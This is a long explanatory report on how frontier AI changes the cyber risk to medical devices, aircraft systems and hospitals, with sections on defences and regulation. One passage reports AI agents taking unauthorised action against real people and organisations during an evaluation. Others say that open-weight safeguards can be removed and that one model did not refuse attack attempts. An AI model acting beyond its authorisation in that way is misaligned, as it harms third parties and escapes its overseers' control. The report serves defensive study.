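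### How long before anyone can download it

OpenAI and Anthropic can watch how customers use their models, block dangerous requests and close accounts. They can't do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, change and run on a private computer. Its maker can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users can often remove that training, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

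The gap between the best models and the best downloadable ones gives defenders some time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks that test a single skill. The 7-month figure comes from the simulated networks, where AISI considers its evidence weaker because it has only a few of them. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a separate estimate of about 5.7 months, from a study with 291 tasks.

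A single score doesn't show how a model's abilities differ between skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined a Chinese model that its maker was about to release for download. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step corporate network in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it was much further behind at writing exploits. The best US models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

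It did not refuse to attack, either. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

The gap of four to seven months between restricted and downloadable models is shorter than the 369 days Abbott took to produce its pacemaker update. A manufacturer that started work when a new ability first appeared in a restricted model would probably still be testing its fix when a downloadable model had similar ability. If the gap stays the same, downloadable models able to solve Zero Energy should appear in the first half of 2027. AISI warns against assuming that the gap will stay the same, because it had not yet seen a downloadable model match the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

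The best models keep improving while defenders prepare. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of this trend. AISI's longest task was 12 hours, and the top models nearly always completed the long tasks, so the test could no longer measure them properly.

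### Firmware and industrial controllers

Manufacturers usually keep their firmware's source code secret, so good results on open-source software may not carry over to medical devices and aircraft. Anyone who has only the machine code must first work out what it does, a process called reverse engineering that used to take a specialist a long time.

Carlini and colleagues found Mythos Preview "extremely capable" of reconstructing plausible source code from a compiled program. The model could then look for flaws in both the reconstruction and the original. They used it to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and in smartphone firmware, where the flaws gave them full control of the phone. They reported no success rate for firmware, and they withheld the details because the makers had not yet released patches.

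Smartphones are an easier subject than most embedded systems because their processors are common and many researchers have written about them. Industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves in factories and waterworks, are more like medical devices. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* on tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use.

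The consulting firm Booz Allen went further, testing AI models in an isolated laboratory on industrial systems unfamiliar to them. Townsend (2026) reported in October, in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapting when something blocked them and making physical equipment move. In one measurement, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

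Tests by Frenos, a security company, had much more uneven results. Its researchers gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks but not carry them out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best downloadable model reached 36.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker ones lacked skill, refused to help or did badly for some other reason.

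None of these tests involved a medical device or a flight computer. Three obstacles would make attacking either one slower than attacking Linux.

To test an exploit for an unusual device, an agent needs either the device or an accurate simulation of it. A failed attempt may leave a real device unresponsive until a person restarts it, whereas an agent can restart a simulated Linux system in seconds.

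Automatic tools can confirm most memory-handling flaws. Firefox received 112 reports of such flaws from Carlini and colleagues' earlier model, and all were correct. No equally reliable tool exists for logic flaws, where the software runs without an error but does something it should not. The pacemakers that did not properly check who was sending a command had this kind of flaw, as do the aircraft radio links that accept messages from anyone. Mythos Preview was good at spotting differences between what a program was meant to do and what it did, but someone with medical or aviation knowledge would still have to judge whether a flaw could hurt anyone.

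A model can consider only so much code at once. Researchers can divide a large program among many copies of a model, but the copies may then miss a flaw that depends on two distant parts of the program.

These obstacles also slow defenders' researchers, and attackers can do harm without overcoming all of them. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt them. The same is probably true of some old medical devices, so an attacker's agent might stop a monitor without gaining control of it.

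An agent could also reach equipment that nobody told it to attack. In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A hospital that uses agents to look for its own weaknesses should keep them away from equipment connected to patients.

### Does obscurity still protect rare devices?

For years, finding vulnerabilities was slow, manual and expensive, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS. Much of that expense is fixed, because an attacker has to study a product and write an exploit once, whether there are 50 copies or 50 million. Attackers could justify that work for Windows but usually not for a rare laboratory instrument, so rare products were partly safe because nobody bothered with them.

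The argument that AI ends this protection can be written as a calculation. An attacker who wants money needs at least this many reachable devices to break even:

devices needed = (cost of analysis + cost of test hardware) ÷ gain per device

With invented figures, and a gain of $100 per device, the result changes as follows:

| Cost of analysis | Cost of test hardware | Devices needed |
|---|---|---|
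| $200,000 | $10,000 | 2,100 |
| $2,000 | $10,000 | 120 |
| $2,000 | None | 20 |

Making the analysis a hundred times cheaper reduces the number of devices needed by a factor of 17.5, because the hardware costs as much as before. The number falls by a factor of 100 only if the attacker needs no hardware, so that analysis is the only cost. Cheaper analysis therefore weakens the protection of rare products most when an attacker can test an exploit entirely in software.

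One of the Linux exploits cost at most $2,000, but the researchers had told the model where the flaw was. For an unknown flaw, the cost of the whole search is a better guide than the cost of the run that succeeded. The successful run on OpenBSD cost under $50, while the whole search cost up to $20,000, which is still cheap compared with months of a specialist's time.

Carlini and colleagues argue that defences that work by making an attack tedious may become much weaker, because models can get through tedious steps quickly when someone runs many of them at once. Defences that put up a hard barrier remain important. Obscurity is a defence of the first kind, since an unusual message format, like that of the CPDLC messages between controllers and pilots, only takes time to understand. A device that checks a cryptographic signature on every command puts up a hard barrier, unless the check is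 flawed.

However, one might expect AI models to do worst on the systems that obscurity protects, because models learn from text and much more has been written about Windows than about a discontinued drug pump. The early results supported this. The best models of February 2026 completed almost a third of the steps on the corporate network even with the smaller budget, but less than a fifth on the industrial one.

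The later evidence is less favourable to it. In May, Mythos Preview completed the corporate network twice as often as the industrial one. However, it made only ten attempts at each, and if the two were equally hard for it, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. Booz Allen's models succeeded on unfamiliar systems. The Zero Energy models made tools they lacked, which should also help with poorly documented equipment, although Zero Energy itself ran on Windows, which is extensively documented.

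The models' unfamiliarity with these systems probably still slows them down, but manufacturers and hospitals no longer seem able to rely on that, particularly for a device that will be in use for another ten years. The need for hardware and for physical or radio access will remain an obstacle for longer.

The break-even calculation may also exaggerate how much criminals' choices will change. A ransomware gang makes money by stopping a hospital's work, and it can already do that through ordinary computers. An exploit for a rare pump would add cost and little income. Cheaper analysis matters more to someone who wants to harm a particular person or disrupt a particular hospital, because one device may be enough and money is not the aim. Such attackers are presumably much rarer, but the difficulty of the work was the main protection against them.

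### No confirmed attack on a device or aircraft

Criminals use AI cyber agents. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used software originally designed for security testing, often with cheap downloadable models. Attackers reportedly used one such tool against the European Commission.

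Nobody has publicly confirmed an AI-assisted attack on a medical device or an aircraft system. Neither the FDA's warnings nor GAO's July 2026 report includes a successful deliberate attack, with or without AI. An attack could be missing from both, and even with good logs, investigators may not be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent chose each step.

The attacks that the NCSC reports having seen give some idea of what to expect first. The agents exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would lack. However, the attacks were faster, more persistent, cheaper and carried out on a larger scale. Three weeks before the NCSC's account, Martin reported that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering. Both can be true, because attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses more often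 before they make much use of new ones.

This suggests that known, unpatched flaws are a more immediate danger to hospitals than exploits that an AI agent invents for a rare device. But NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned in November that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If this forecast is right, the attacks will come well before most of the pumps, monitors and aircraft now in service are retired.

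## How exposed each kind of device is at the end of 2026

If AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure come within two years, a pacemaker and a hospital scanner will face very different risks. Each device's risk depends on whether it has a flaw, whether an attacker can reach it, how much skill and time it takes to exploit the flaw, and whether someone can fix or shield the device first.

AI has already reduced the skill an attacker needs. *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that people with little security training used Mythos to produce working exploits overnight. AI has also made it unsafe to assume that any kind of device is free of flaws.

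An AI model can't carry a transmitter within range of a patient or walk up to a parked aircraft. It also doesn't, by itself, get through a well-separated network or stop a nurse from checking a dose or a pilot from questioning a strange instruction by voice. Devices therefore differ in exposure mostly because of who can reach them and how soon anyone can fix them.

| Kind of device | What AI plausibly changes | What AI does not change | Strength of the evidence |
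|---|---|---|---|
| Implants | Less skill needed to analyse firmware and radio messages | An attacker needs to be near the patient; updates need a clinic visit | Good on flaws, none on AI |
| Infusion pumps and bedside monitors | Rare designs become cheaper to study; intruders move through networks faster | Real isolation; staff who check patients | Moderate, from tests on industrial equipment |
| Imaging and laboratory systems | Faster exploits for known flaws in ordinary software | The wait for the manufacturer's approved patch | Good, because AI tests used similar software |
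| Flight-critical computers | Faster reading of code, if an attacker has it | Separation from other networks; backup systems and crew | Weak, with no public AI test |
| Aircraft radio links | Less time needed to learn message rules | Need for a transmitter within range; voice checks | Good on flaws, none on AI |
| Ground and maintenance computers | Faster intrusion into ordinary laptops and servers | Checks that software is genuine before it runs on an aircraft | Good on ordinary networks, none on airlines |

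### Implants

Researchers have found serious flaws in implants since 2008, and AI should make the next ones easier to find. An attacker would still need a sample implant to test an exploit on, and would then have to get close to the patient. An attacker could affect many people at once only through equipment that serves many patients, such as home transmitters and the manufacturer's own computers. Manufacturers can patch that equipment without a clinic visit, as happened with transmitters in 2017.

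The exposure is therefore still low for an ordinary patient. It is probably higher for someone a determined attacker wants to harm, because a lack of expertise used to hinder even attackers who could get close.

### Infusion pumps and bedside monitors

AI matters more for these devices than for implants because an intruder can reach them over a hospital's network. A model can help the intruder get through the ordinary computers along the way and understand an unusual device once they reach it.

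The evidence for the second part is indirect. Booz Allen's models operated unfamiliar industrial equipment, but nobody has published a similar test on a pump. Frenos' results with industrial targets were uneven, so some capable models might fail.

Staff are a patient's last protection, but how much they can help depends on what goes wrong. A nurse is likely to notice a blank monitor but much less likely to notice a pump that runs slightly too fast.

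A pump's exposure depends more on the network around it than on its age. An old pump that can communicate with only one server may be safer than a new one on an open network. AI is increasing the already substantial exposure of pumps that hospitals have isolated poorly, but it has changed much less for those that are well isolated.

### Imaging and laboratory systems

Many scanners and laboratory instruments depend on ordinary operating systems, so the AI results on Windows networks and Linux apply to them fairly directly. An attacker can also test an exploit on an ordinary computer instead of buying a scanner. Forescout, which sells network security, analysed more than 2 million devices at 45 health care organisations in May 2024 and listed imaging workstations among the most vulnerable. That may be partly because so many people look for flaws in ordinary software, but attackers can still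 use those flaws once they are known.

In November 2026, *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reported a flaw, found with AI, in Java, a programming language used in much business software. An attacker could use it to take over a server without a password. CISA told organisations to look for affected copies inside other companies' applications as well as their own. Hospital teams checked their networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026).

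The day after CISA's warning, the American Hospital Association knew of no effect on hospital operations apart from the work of responding. One day is too short to conclude much, because attackers may have needed longer. Researchers had cautioned that the flaw would not be easy to exploit (Geller, 2026, *Critical Java vulnerability could help hackers compromise many popular applications*).

Still, this is roughly how AI-assisted discovery should work. A security company found the flaw, and Oracle, which maintains Java, had a patch ready when CISA issued its warning. A hospital could install that patch on its own servers at once. But if a scanner contained its own copy of Java, the hospital would normally have to wait for the scanner's manufacturer.

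These systems were already exposed before AI agents became capable, and they are more exposed now. The usual harm is delay, since a criminal who wants a ransom has little reason to alter images.

### Flight computers, radio links and ground computers

To interfere with a flight-critical computer, an attacker would need its software, then a realistic set of connected computers to test against, then a way past the separation between the aircraft's networks. AI helps mainly with analysing the software. Once someone recognises a dangerous flaw, regulators can also ground the aircraft type, which limits how long passengers are exposed.

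The exposure of flight computers therefore appears low, but this judgement is tentative because manufacturers publish little of their security testing. It would also need revising for any old airliner whose owner adds outside connections.

Aircraft radio links are already exposed, even without AI. Their main weakness, the lack of authentication, is public knowledge, so nobody needs AI to find it. A model might help an attacker learn the message rules faster, but the attacker would still need a transmitter within range. Tests on real cockpit equipment and the false collision alerts near Washington show that false signals can affect crews, and a general fix is years away.

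Mechanics load aircraft software from laptops and servers much like those at other companies. AI agents can break into such computers, at least in simulations, so AI has probably changed the risk to aviation most here. An intruder still might not be able to change how an aircraft flies, because many aircraft systems can check a digital signature, a mathematical proof that software came from its manufacturer and hasn't been altered. If an older aircraft computer can't make that check, the airline has to rely on controlling its laptops and on mechanics confirming what they have installed.

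Unlike a flight computer, a maintenance laptop can get a security update the week it is released, without recertification. An airline can also keep the laptop off the internet and use it only for maintenance. How exposed these laptops are depends heavily on how careful each airline is, and reducing that exposure costs little compared with changing an aircraft.

### Attackers mostly need only ordinary computers

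One objection to focusing on medical devices is that criminals don't need to hack them to attack a hospital or harm its patients. Hodson states that attackers typically reach hospitals through weaknesses in ordinary IT systems. The two deaths that Wirth linked to ransomware followed a pathology outage and communication delays, not a hacked device.

Recent experience supports the objection. After Mythos Preview appeared, Health-ISAC wrote in *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* that it expected unregulated AI tools for finding vulnerabilities to spread across the internet by mid-to-late 2026. The AI-assisted attacks the NCSC reported that autumn fit this forecast, but they exploited no new weaknesses. Chris Newton-Smith, who heads the company IO, similarly told *Infosecurity Europe* (Muncaster, 2026) that AI is amplifying weaknesses health care already had.

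For most hospitals, the first priority is strong controls on staff accounts, working backups and prompt patching of office computers, which will prevent more harm than searching for flaws in one rare pump. Much of this work also protects medical devices, because their network isolation depends on those accounts and computers.

But the objection applies only to attackers who want money, not to someone who wants to hurt a particular patient. Devices also affect how long an ordinary attack lasts, because staff need to know that each pump and monitor is safe to use again after an intruder has been on the network. That is hard to establish for a device that doesn't keep proper logs.

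### Protecting a device that nobody can patch

Protection starts with an inventory, because a hospital cannot isolate a device it does not know about. Completeness matters more than speed. Take an invented hospital with 100 unpatchable devices, all reachable by an attacker and all due to stay in use for five more years:

| What the hospital does | Exposed device-days over five years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 182,500 |
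| Isolates all 100 after 90 days | 9,000 |
| Isolates 90 after 30 days and never finds the other 10 | 20,950 |

The faster hospital has more than twice the exposure of the slower one, and 87% of the faster hospital's exposure comes from the ten devices it missed. Real inventories are often poor. Rob Demain, chief executive of the security company e2e-assure, told Muncaster that "large parts of the network are invisible" in most health care organisations. Demain's company sells monitoring, but the lack of national figures on legacy devices also suggests that inventories are poor.

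**Isolation** means putting a device on its own part of the network and letting it communicate only with the few computers it needs. A pump may need one server that sends it drug settings, and no access to email or the internet. But care also depends on links to patient records and to manufacturers' support staff. Each link is an exception to the isolation, and an intruder can get in through any one that is badly protected.

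Hospitals also relax security for good reasons. Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven, interviewed in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), said that ward computers may stay logged in for a whole shift. Hospitals have emergency access rules that let a clinician open a record first and justify it afterwards. Preuveneers said that people work around controls that get in their way, so a stricter rule may weaken isolation in practice.

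There is little public data on how well hospitals isolate their devices. Erik Decker's 55% measures how many had adopted recommended practices for medical devices, but not how well those practices stop attackers. *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition* (Coker, 2026) describes a Forescout study of more than 2.5 million devices at more than 50 organisations. The study found over 5,500 systems exposed to the internet, or roughly 110 per organisation and about 0.2% of the devices. These systems included patient records and image archives. Being exposed to the internet does not prove that a system can be broken into.

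Although the percentage is small, one exposed system can be enough to let an intruder into a hospital's network. The count also doesn't show how many pumps the intruder could then reach. A hospital can find out by hiring testers to try to reach them, provided the testers stay away from equipment connected to patients.

Removing unused connections is simpler and often better. An attacker can't get in through a blocked port or a disabled wireless link, however capable their AI model is. The locks that the FAA required on some business jets work this way. A hospital should ask the manufacturer first, because a service technician may need a port that the ward never uses.

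Many old devices can't run security software, so monitoring has to take place on the network. Unusual traffic should stand out there, because a device such as a pump communicates with the same few computers in much the same way every day. But in a hospital with 1,700 connected devices, even one false alarm per device every 100 days would give staff 17 to investigate each day. Monitoring also helps only if someone can act in time, and some AI agents have crossed test networks in minutes.

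If these protections fail, staff need a **manual fallback**. For many pumps this can be simple, because a trained nurse can set the rate by hand while the pump is off the network. The ward loses automatic records and some protection against typing mistakes, so staff need to practise. A scanner has no manual equivalent, so the fallback is a second machine or another hospital. Pilots are better prepared, because they train regularly for the loss of instruments and data links.

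None of these measures repairs the device. Isolation also tends to weaken as staff add connections and move equipment. A hospital that isolates an unpatchable device should therefore set a replacement date at the same time, or it can easily end up relying on a temporary protection for another ten years.

### AI on the defenders' side

The largest public effort to speed up hospital patching is UPGRADE, an ARPA-H programme managed by Andrew Carney. ARPA-H announced it as an investment of more than $50 million. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists ten teams that can receive a combined total of up to $43 million if they meet their milestones. The programme is meant to help hospitals secure vulnerable equipment "in days instead of months".

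ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* divides the work into four parts:

- a platform from which hospital staff can manage flaws and fixes
- digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a hospital's equipment
- automatic detection of flaws
- automatic development of defences

The digital twins may be the most valuable part, because hospitals put off patches partly because they are unsure of the side effects. Northeastern University is building these simulations of devices across an entire hospital system to reduce that uncertainty. But a simulation is useful only if it behaves like the real equipment, and reproducing thousands of unusual devices is a large task.

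The team led by Siemens Healthineers has $6.9 million for the first phase of a project called SHIELD. The team plans to simulate how patients, staff and equipment interact, then use the results to recommend which systems to patch first and when. It would also suggest other rooms, staff and appointment times while a machine is out of use. Hodson reports that clinical staff delay updates because they fear disruption, so better scheduling addresses a cause of slow patching. The partners include poorly funded rural hospitals, which need this help more than large medical centres do.

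The UPGRADE programme is a sensible plan, but ARPA-H does not appear to have published any result showing that it has sped up patching at a hospital. The June 2026 announcement of SHIELD describes what the team intends to do.

In an earlier ARPA-H programme, the research company STR and its partners built tools that automatically search a device's firmware for flaws without the source code. CIO Influence's *Next Generation Cybersecurity Tools Accelerate Discovery and Remediation*, a text from the developers, credits the tools with finding the bedside monitor flaws that led to the FDA and CISA warnings of January 2025. One tool then confirmed mathematically that the manufacturer's update closed a critical flaw.

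That second step is useful because hospitals normally have to trust a manufacturer's word that an update works. Clinical testing is still necessary, because a patch that provably removes one flaw could still stop the monitor from measuring a heartbeat correctly. The developers' announcement does not mention the monitor's hidden connection to an outside address, so the verified fix may have been for a different problem in the same device.

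STR's larger claims need caution too. Its lead researcher put the number of legacy medical devices in US health care facilities at over 30 million, with 6.2 vulnerabilities each. That device count is about three times Decker's estimate for connected devices of every kind in US hospitals. STR may have included devices with no network connection, or devices in facilities other than hospitals, but its announcement doesn't explain how it counted them.

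### Finding flaws faster than anyone can install fixes

Finding flaws faster helps attackers more than defenders, even though both can use the same models. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as an exploit works, while a defender has to get a fix onto every device. Fortune (2026) reported in April that AI was already finding flaws far faster than companies could patch them.

Suppose manufacturers release 25 fixes a month for a hospital's devices, and its staff can install 20. The backlog grows by 5 a month. If AI doubles the number of fixes to 50, the staff still install 20, and the backlog grows by 30. After a year the hospital has 360 fixes waiting instead of 60.

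This example makes finding flaws look worse than it is, because one update can fix many flaws and takes about as long to install as an update that fixes one. Finding more flaws before an update goes out therefore adds almost no work for the hospital. Finding them before a device goes on sale is better still. If a device will never get a patch, knowing about a flaw can still show its owner which connection to block.

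How much AI helps protect equipment already in use in hospitals depends on which step of fixing a flaw it speeds up. A flaw might need 60 days for writing a fix, 120 for testing it and 300 for installing it everywhere, or 480 days in all. Using AI to cut the writing to 5 days would shorten the total by only 11%, while halving the testing and installation times instead would shorten it by 44%. The simulations and scheduling tools in UPGRADE are aimed at testing and installation, so they are likely to help old equipment more than another way of finding flaws would.

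### Outdated cryptography

Digital signatures are a barrier that patience alone does not overcome, but only as long as the mathematics behind them is sound.

Much of that mathematics relies on problems that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve, as Peter Shor showed in 1994. This includes the common forms of public-key cryptography, which let two computers agree on a secret key or let one prove its identity to another. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with methods that run on ordinary computers but rely on different problems. Chase and colleagues list forged software updates among the dangers if medical devices don't switch, with effects ranging from a device that stops working to one that an attacker fully controls.

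AI models, like quantum computers, are a concern for cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had informed the US government and were withholding their methods. They also said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

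The statement does not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which medical devices or aircraft use them. But it weakens the assumption that old cryptography will stay safe until a large quantum computer exists, and device manufacturers may have based their schedules on that assumption. It is not evidence that anyone can forge an update for a pump.

Hospitals cannot move nearly as fast as the two AI companies. If they replace a fifteenth of their devices each year, they will replace about 4% by the end of June 2027, and some of the new ones will still use the old methods. According to Coker, Forescout found that 6% of connected medical devices had software that could support post-quantum methods, compared with 50% of ordinary IT equipment. The share was 16% for hospital equipment that Forescout classes as operational technology, meaning computers that control physical processes.

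Those percentages cover only SSH, a common way of logging in to a computer remotely, and not how a device protects its updates or radio messages. Coker writes that most medical devices "cannot be upgraded", but the study counted what devices were using, not what their manufacturers could install. Forescout also has a commercial interest, because it sells a dashboard for tracking readiness. Even so, the gap between medical and ordinary equipment is large, and it fits what else is known about how slowly medical devices change.

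Some devices will be unable to switch to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum methods may need more memory, more code and longer messages, which is a problem for a small implant whose battery has to last for years. Chase and colleagues point out that if a doctor can reprogram an implant only through a medical procedure, nobody is likely to operate just to change its cryptography. New devices will also have to communicate with old ones. Supporting both methods makes the new devices more complicated, and the old link remains a risk for as long as it is in use.

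Breaking a signature method exposes some devices more than others. A device that accepts unauthenticated commands loses no protection against false ones, because it never checked signatures. The same is true of most aircraft radio links. Devices that depend on signatures to reject false software lose more protection, and these tend to be the newer and better-designed ones.

Attackers can also copy encrypted medical records now and read them once the encryption fails, and medical histories stay sensitive for decades. Only 31% of the internet-exposed systems in Forescout's study supported TLS 1.3, the only version of the standard web encryption protocol that can support post-quantum methods.

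A scanner delivered in 2027 may still be in use in 2042, so the hospital's purchase contract should require either post-quantum cryptography from the start or enough spare memory and processing power to add it later.

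## Which rules have measurably improved security

Regulators in medicine and aviation have introduced many security rules since 2008 but have rarely measured the results. No published study appears to show that any of these rules reduced serious flaws in new products, or harm to patients and passengers. There is better evidence that some rules led manufacturers to report more flaws, and that airworthiness directives get fixes installed quickly once a fix is available.

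### What would count as improvement

A rule could improve security in four ways, and each needs its own measurement:

| Improvement | What someone would have to measure | Public data |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer serious flaws in new products | Flaws per product, after equally hard searches before and after the rule | None |
| Faster fixes | Days from the private report to a finished fix | A few individual cases |
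| More devices fixed | Share of affected devices that have the fix or are out of use | A few individual cases |
| Less harm | Injuries, deaths and interrupted treatment | No known injuries from hacked devices, before or after any rule |

Harm matters most, but it is a poor measure of whether a rule worked because the known number of injuries started at zero and cannot fall. If a rule halved the yearly chance of a serious attack from 4% to 2%, the probability of ten years without an attack would rise from 66% to 82%. A decade without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the rule worked.

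Most of the available data are counts of advisories or recalls, which can rise while security improves. For example, a manufacturer might publish 10 of the 100 flaws in its products, then remove 50 and publish 30 of the remaining 50. The number of published flaws would triple even though its products had half as many flaws.

Such counts are also an unreliable way to compare manufacturers. Medcrypt, which sells security services to device makers, analyzed US government advisories from 2013 through 2024 in *What the Medical Device Industry Can Learn From Past Cybersecurity Vulnerability Disclosures* (2025). Four manufacturers accounted for 200 of the 433 vulnerabilities. These manufacturers may make less secure products, but they may also sell more products, search harder for vulnerabilities or report them more honestly. A hospital that avoided all four could end up buying from a company that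 doesn't disclose its vulnerabilities.

### Voluntary guidance

The FDA's guidance of October 2014 recommended that manufacturers consider security while designing a device. *Cybersecurity Features of Digital Medical Devices* (Stern, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), the best study of the guidance's possible effect, analysed the FDA's public summaries of devices it authorised from 2002 through 2016. About 14% of the devices contained software. Among those, the share whose summary mentioned cybersecurity rose from an average of 1.4% in the first decade to 5.5% in 2015 and 2016.

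The average for the whole period was 2.13%. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* gives this same percentage for medical devices in 2016, which makes the most recent figures look worse than they were. Even so, more than 90% of summaries for devices with software did not mention security after the guidance came out.

The increase fits the timing of the guidance, but this is weak evidence that the guidance caused it. The study had no comparison group, and the two averages leave out 2012 to 2014, so they do not show whether the share was already rising. Manufacturers were also adding wireless and network connections to their devices, which would have given them more reason to mention security even without the guidance. A summary that mentions security also does not show that the device is secure.

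Security advisories became much more frequent after the FDA's December 2016 guidance for devices already on sale. Davis, in *Is FDA doing enough to support medical device security?*, reported Medcrypt's count of 12 advisories from six manufacturers between 2013 and the guidance, and 35 from 18 manufacturers in the next 19 months. The rate rose from about one every four months to almost two a month, though the monthly rates given in the article don't match its own counts. Medcrypt's *What Medical Device Manufacturers Should Learn in 2021* (2021) counted 92 advisories since the guidance.

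The tripling in the number of manufacturers is the most useful part of this evidence, because it more likely reflects more companies deciding to report than a sudden drop in product quality. Severity scores also fell, as you would expect if companies had begun reporting less serious flaws. Mike Kijewski, Medcrypt's chief executive, told Davis that the rise "may actually be a good thing".

Other events could have contributed. The dispute over St. Jude's heart devices began four months before the guidance, and WannaCry spread five months after it. Devices were also becoming more connected. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* examined 1,845 recalls from 2009 to 2011 and found that only 31 involved devices capable of wireless communication.

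Medcrypt's later analysis gives little sign that the underlying flaws changed. It traces 59.8% of them to user authentication and coding defects, a pattern Medcrypt describes as remarkably consistent over the years. This is only mild evidence against the guidance, because many of the later advisories presumably concerned devices designed before it, and because the mix of causes would have stayed the same even if manufacturers had halved every kind of flaw.

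The guidance therefore probably made manufacturers more open about flaws, but there is no good evidence that it made their devices harder to attack.

### Compulsory review before sale

FDA reviewers already considered security before section 524B made it compulsory for new connected devices in 2023. *FDA Should Further Integrate Its Review of Cybersecurity*, a 2018 study by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), urged the agency to make security a fuller part of its reviews. Any comparison of devices from before and after 2023 therefore compares a partial security review with a compulsory one.

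The clearest change is in the FDA's letters to applicants. When a letter lists a deficiency, the manufacturer has to supply more information before the review can finish. Naomi Schwartz (2024) writes in *One Year Later*, an article for Medcrypt, that letters with any security deficiencies listed 15 on average, according to the FDA. Before the law, reviewers had to tie each security concern to more general rules on quality and risk, so manufacturers found it easier to push back.

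The FDA has not published the share of applications that receive such letters. Medcrypt saw a 700% increase in them among the manufacturers it worked with in the year after October 2023. But manufacturers with difficult letters are more likely to hire Medcrypt, and the company does not give the starting number. The FDA's requests for more information of any kind increased much less. It sent them in the first round of review for 63% to 68% of 510(k) applications in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, and for about 70% since then. Both findings could be right if reviewers mostly added security questions to letters they would have sent anyway.

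More deficiencies do not necessarily mean worse devices, because some of the 15 may come from a badly organised application. The FDA expects an application to include at least four views of the device's security architecture, which show how its parts connect and where an attacker might get in. At an industry discussion that RAPS (2025) reported, one speaker warned that reviewers would list a deficiency if they couldn't clearly see all four. Another speaker's company gives reviewers a table showing where to find each document.

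Others are clearly about the device. Naomi Schwartz mentions obsolete cryptography, and says that most letters with security deficiencies criticise the manufacturer's threat model, its analysis of who might attack the device and how. Blue Goat Cyber, the consultancy that Christian Espinosa runs, has analysed more than 30 letters received through August 2026. It cautions that its percentages describe only its own clients' letters, not all applications. It also advertises that it has supported more than 275 applications and that the FDA has rejected none of them on security grounds. If that is typical, the review mainly makes manufacturers add to their applications, and it is unclear how often they also improve the device.

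Researchers could test fairly well whether the law improved security, because whether it applies depends on a device's application date. They could take similar devices whose applications were filed just before and just after 29 March 2023, have the same testers spend the same time on each, and compare the serious flaws they find. The comparison could overstate the law's effect, since manufacturers with weak security may have hurried to apply before the deadline. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

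Waiting for flaws to become public would take longer, because that happens an average of 3.2 years after purchase. Many flaws in devices that hospitals bought in 2024 would not be known until 2027 or later. Because of this delay, many of the advisories published in 2024 probably concerned older devices that the law does not cover. Medcrypt's finding that references to patches in those advisories fell by 22% is therefore weak evidence against the law.

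Compulsory review has clearly changed what manufacturers have to show the FDA, but its effect on device security is still unmeasured. It is the most promising rule for new devices because a manufacturer that does not comply cannot sell the product.

### Recalls

GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) analysed 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, for defects of every kind. Manufacturers started all of them voluntarily, although the FDA had identified the problem in 4% of cases. The FDA has had the power to order a recall since 1990 and has used it four times, most recently in 1992. The power may still prompt voluntary recalls, because manufacturers know the FDA could force them to act.

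When GAO analyzed the recalls, 62% were ongoing. Class I recalls that the FDA had formally closed took an average of 632 business days, or about two and a half years. That overstates how long the devices stayed faulty, because on average 263 of those days came after the manufacturer had finished its work. But the average leaves out the slowest cases, since the FDA had closed only 98 of the 350 Class I recalls.

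Recalls have become slower. In 2011, GAO reported that closed Class I recalls begun from 2005 through 2009 had taken an average of 516 days. That figure may be in calendar days, which would make the slowdown even greater.

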